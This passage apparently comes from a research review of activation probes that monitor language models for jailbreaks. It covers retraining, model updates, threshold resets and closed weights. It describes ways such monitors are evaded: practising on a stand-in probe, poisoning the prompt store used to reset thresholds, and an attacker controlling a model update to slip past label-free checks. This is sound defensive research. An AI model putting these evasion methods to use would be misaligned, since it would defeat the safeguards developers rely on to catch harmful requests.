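| 3-billion-parameter model, all weights trained | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Model a third of that size, all weights trained | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
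| Small classifier on a fixed 3-billion-parameter model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Retraining the small classifier on its own labels made it slightly worse, while retraining it on human labels made it better. Piet and colleagues ran this comparison only once, so small differences mean little, but the results suggest that probes can keep up with new jailbreaks if someone supplies correct labels.

Self-labelling fails when attacks change suddenly, because a classifier that misses a new attack labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label. On two kinds of automated attack absent from its training data, the self-trained classifier caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that got harmful replies. Another monitor, which tested whether a suspicious prompt would also get the model to answer other harmful questions, caught 51% and 79%. It relies on what a jailbreak does, which an attacker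 can't change as freely as its wording. It is slower, so it is better suited to finding new attacks for the training data than to blocking them.

These results are probably better than one would get today. The jailbreaks date from 2023, and 3,000 of the 3,900 came from only 76 templates, which the researchers sampled according to their popularity on a website. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier.

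### Is a cheap replacement a different monitor?

Developers can fit a new probe much faster than they can train a new text classifier, and could plausibly train a probe on a new jailbreak within a day of discovering it. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that a few positive examples may be enough to train a probe, at least for simple concepts.

Replacing a probe quickly helps only if the new probe differs from the old one. In the study by Aremu and colleagues, attackers who had practised on one probe evaded a second, independently trained probe 93% of the time. A developer who replaces a defeated probe with another trained in the same way should therefore expect most of the successful attacks to keep working. The replacement needs to be trained on examples of the new attack or differ from the old probe in some other way.

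Activations may give a lasting advantage because probes can use many different directions in them to detect harmful requests. Youstra and colleagues fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this. The first 100 directions all detected harmful requests about as well as the original, and later ones stayed better than chance up to about the 300th. A developer could in principle keep many probes in reserve, each using a different direction. But the study's data contained no harmless enciphered messages, so some of these directions may detect ciphers instead of harm. The researchers also didn't test how evading one probe affects the others.

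### When the model changes

Updating a model changes its activations, which can make a probe trained on the earlier version inaccurate. Duan trained probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and retested the unchanged probes. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases, compared with 43% for light fine-tuning and 54% for fine-tuning a model whose weights were already at low precision.

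Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss. The information was still in the activations but had moved to a different direction. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map between the two sets of activations. This worked for all 111 damaged probes in the main test. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* proposes probes designed to avoid the problem, which use an activation's similarity to the activations from a set of reference prompts. In its tests, ordinary probes also lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC on one small model after safety fine-tuning.

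AUROC understates how much a model update can degrade a frozen probe. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold for an FPR of 1%, then kept the probe and threshold fixed through 16 public model updates. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1% to 15%, although no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.006. That update raised the scores of harmless and harmful prompts together, which preserved their order but pushed many harmless prompts over the threshold.

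In a cascade, this would send 15 times as many harmless exchanges to the second classifier. Since that classifier accounts for nearly all of the cost, an unnoticed update could undo much of the saving that justified using the probe.

Duan's kind of repair doesn't fix this on its own. Shire and Kim tried two versions of it, and one left the FPR off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked much better, bringing the average FPR to within 4% of its target without new labels. A careful developer can therefore refit after each update with little effort.

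Resetting the probe's threshold from a store of prompts means that the store must be protected. When harmful prompts made up 1% of a store of 1,000, the reset threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of attacks. If the threshold is set to flag 1% of the store, the ten highest scores determine it, so ten harmful prompts are enough to push it too high. Shire and Kim also simulated an attacker who controls the model update itself. In three of five attempts, this attacker reduced detection for one type of harm without setting off either of the two label-free checks that a developer might run. A separate text classifier would not have this weakness, because changing the main model does not change the classifier.

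### Why closed weights matter

The attackers who evaded the ordinary probe 93% of the time had practised on a stand-in probe, which an attacker can't train without the model's activations. Anthropic's red-teamers had none, which may help explain why they found only one serious breach, although a text classifier also protected the model.

A developer can keep a text classifier private too, and Anthropic does. But an attacker can train an imitation of a text classifier on public examples of harmful requests using any open model, while imitating a probe requires the main model's own activations, or something very close to them. It is unclear how useful an imitation text classifier would be, since practising on a related classifier did not help against either text classifier in the study by Aremu and colleagues.

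Something close may be available to an attacker when a company builds its product on an open model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. Shire and Kim report that Tsatsos judged the probes reusable by AUROC, though the probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful. If a probe carries over from a public model to its private successor, an evasion might carry over as well. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret would then protect the probe less than the company expects. A secret key is most useful in this situation, because the attacker can obtain nearly everything else.

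For a fully closed model, the protection lasts as long as the weights stay private.
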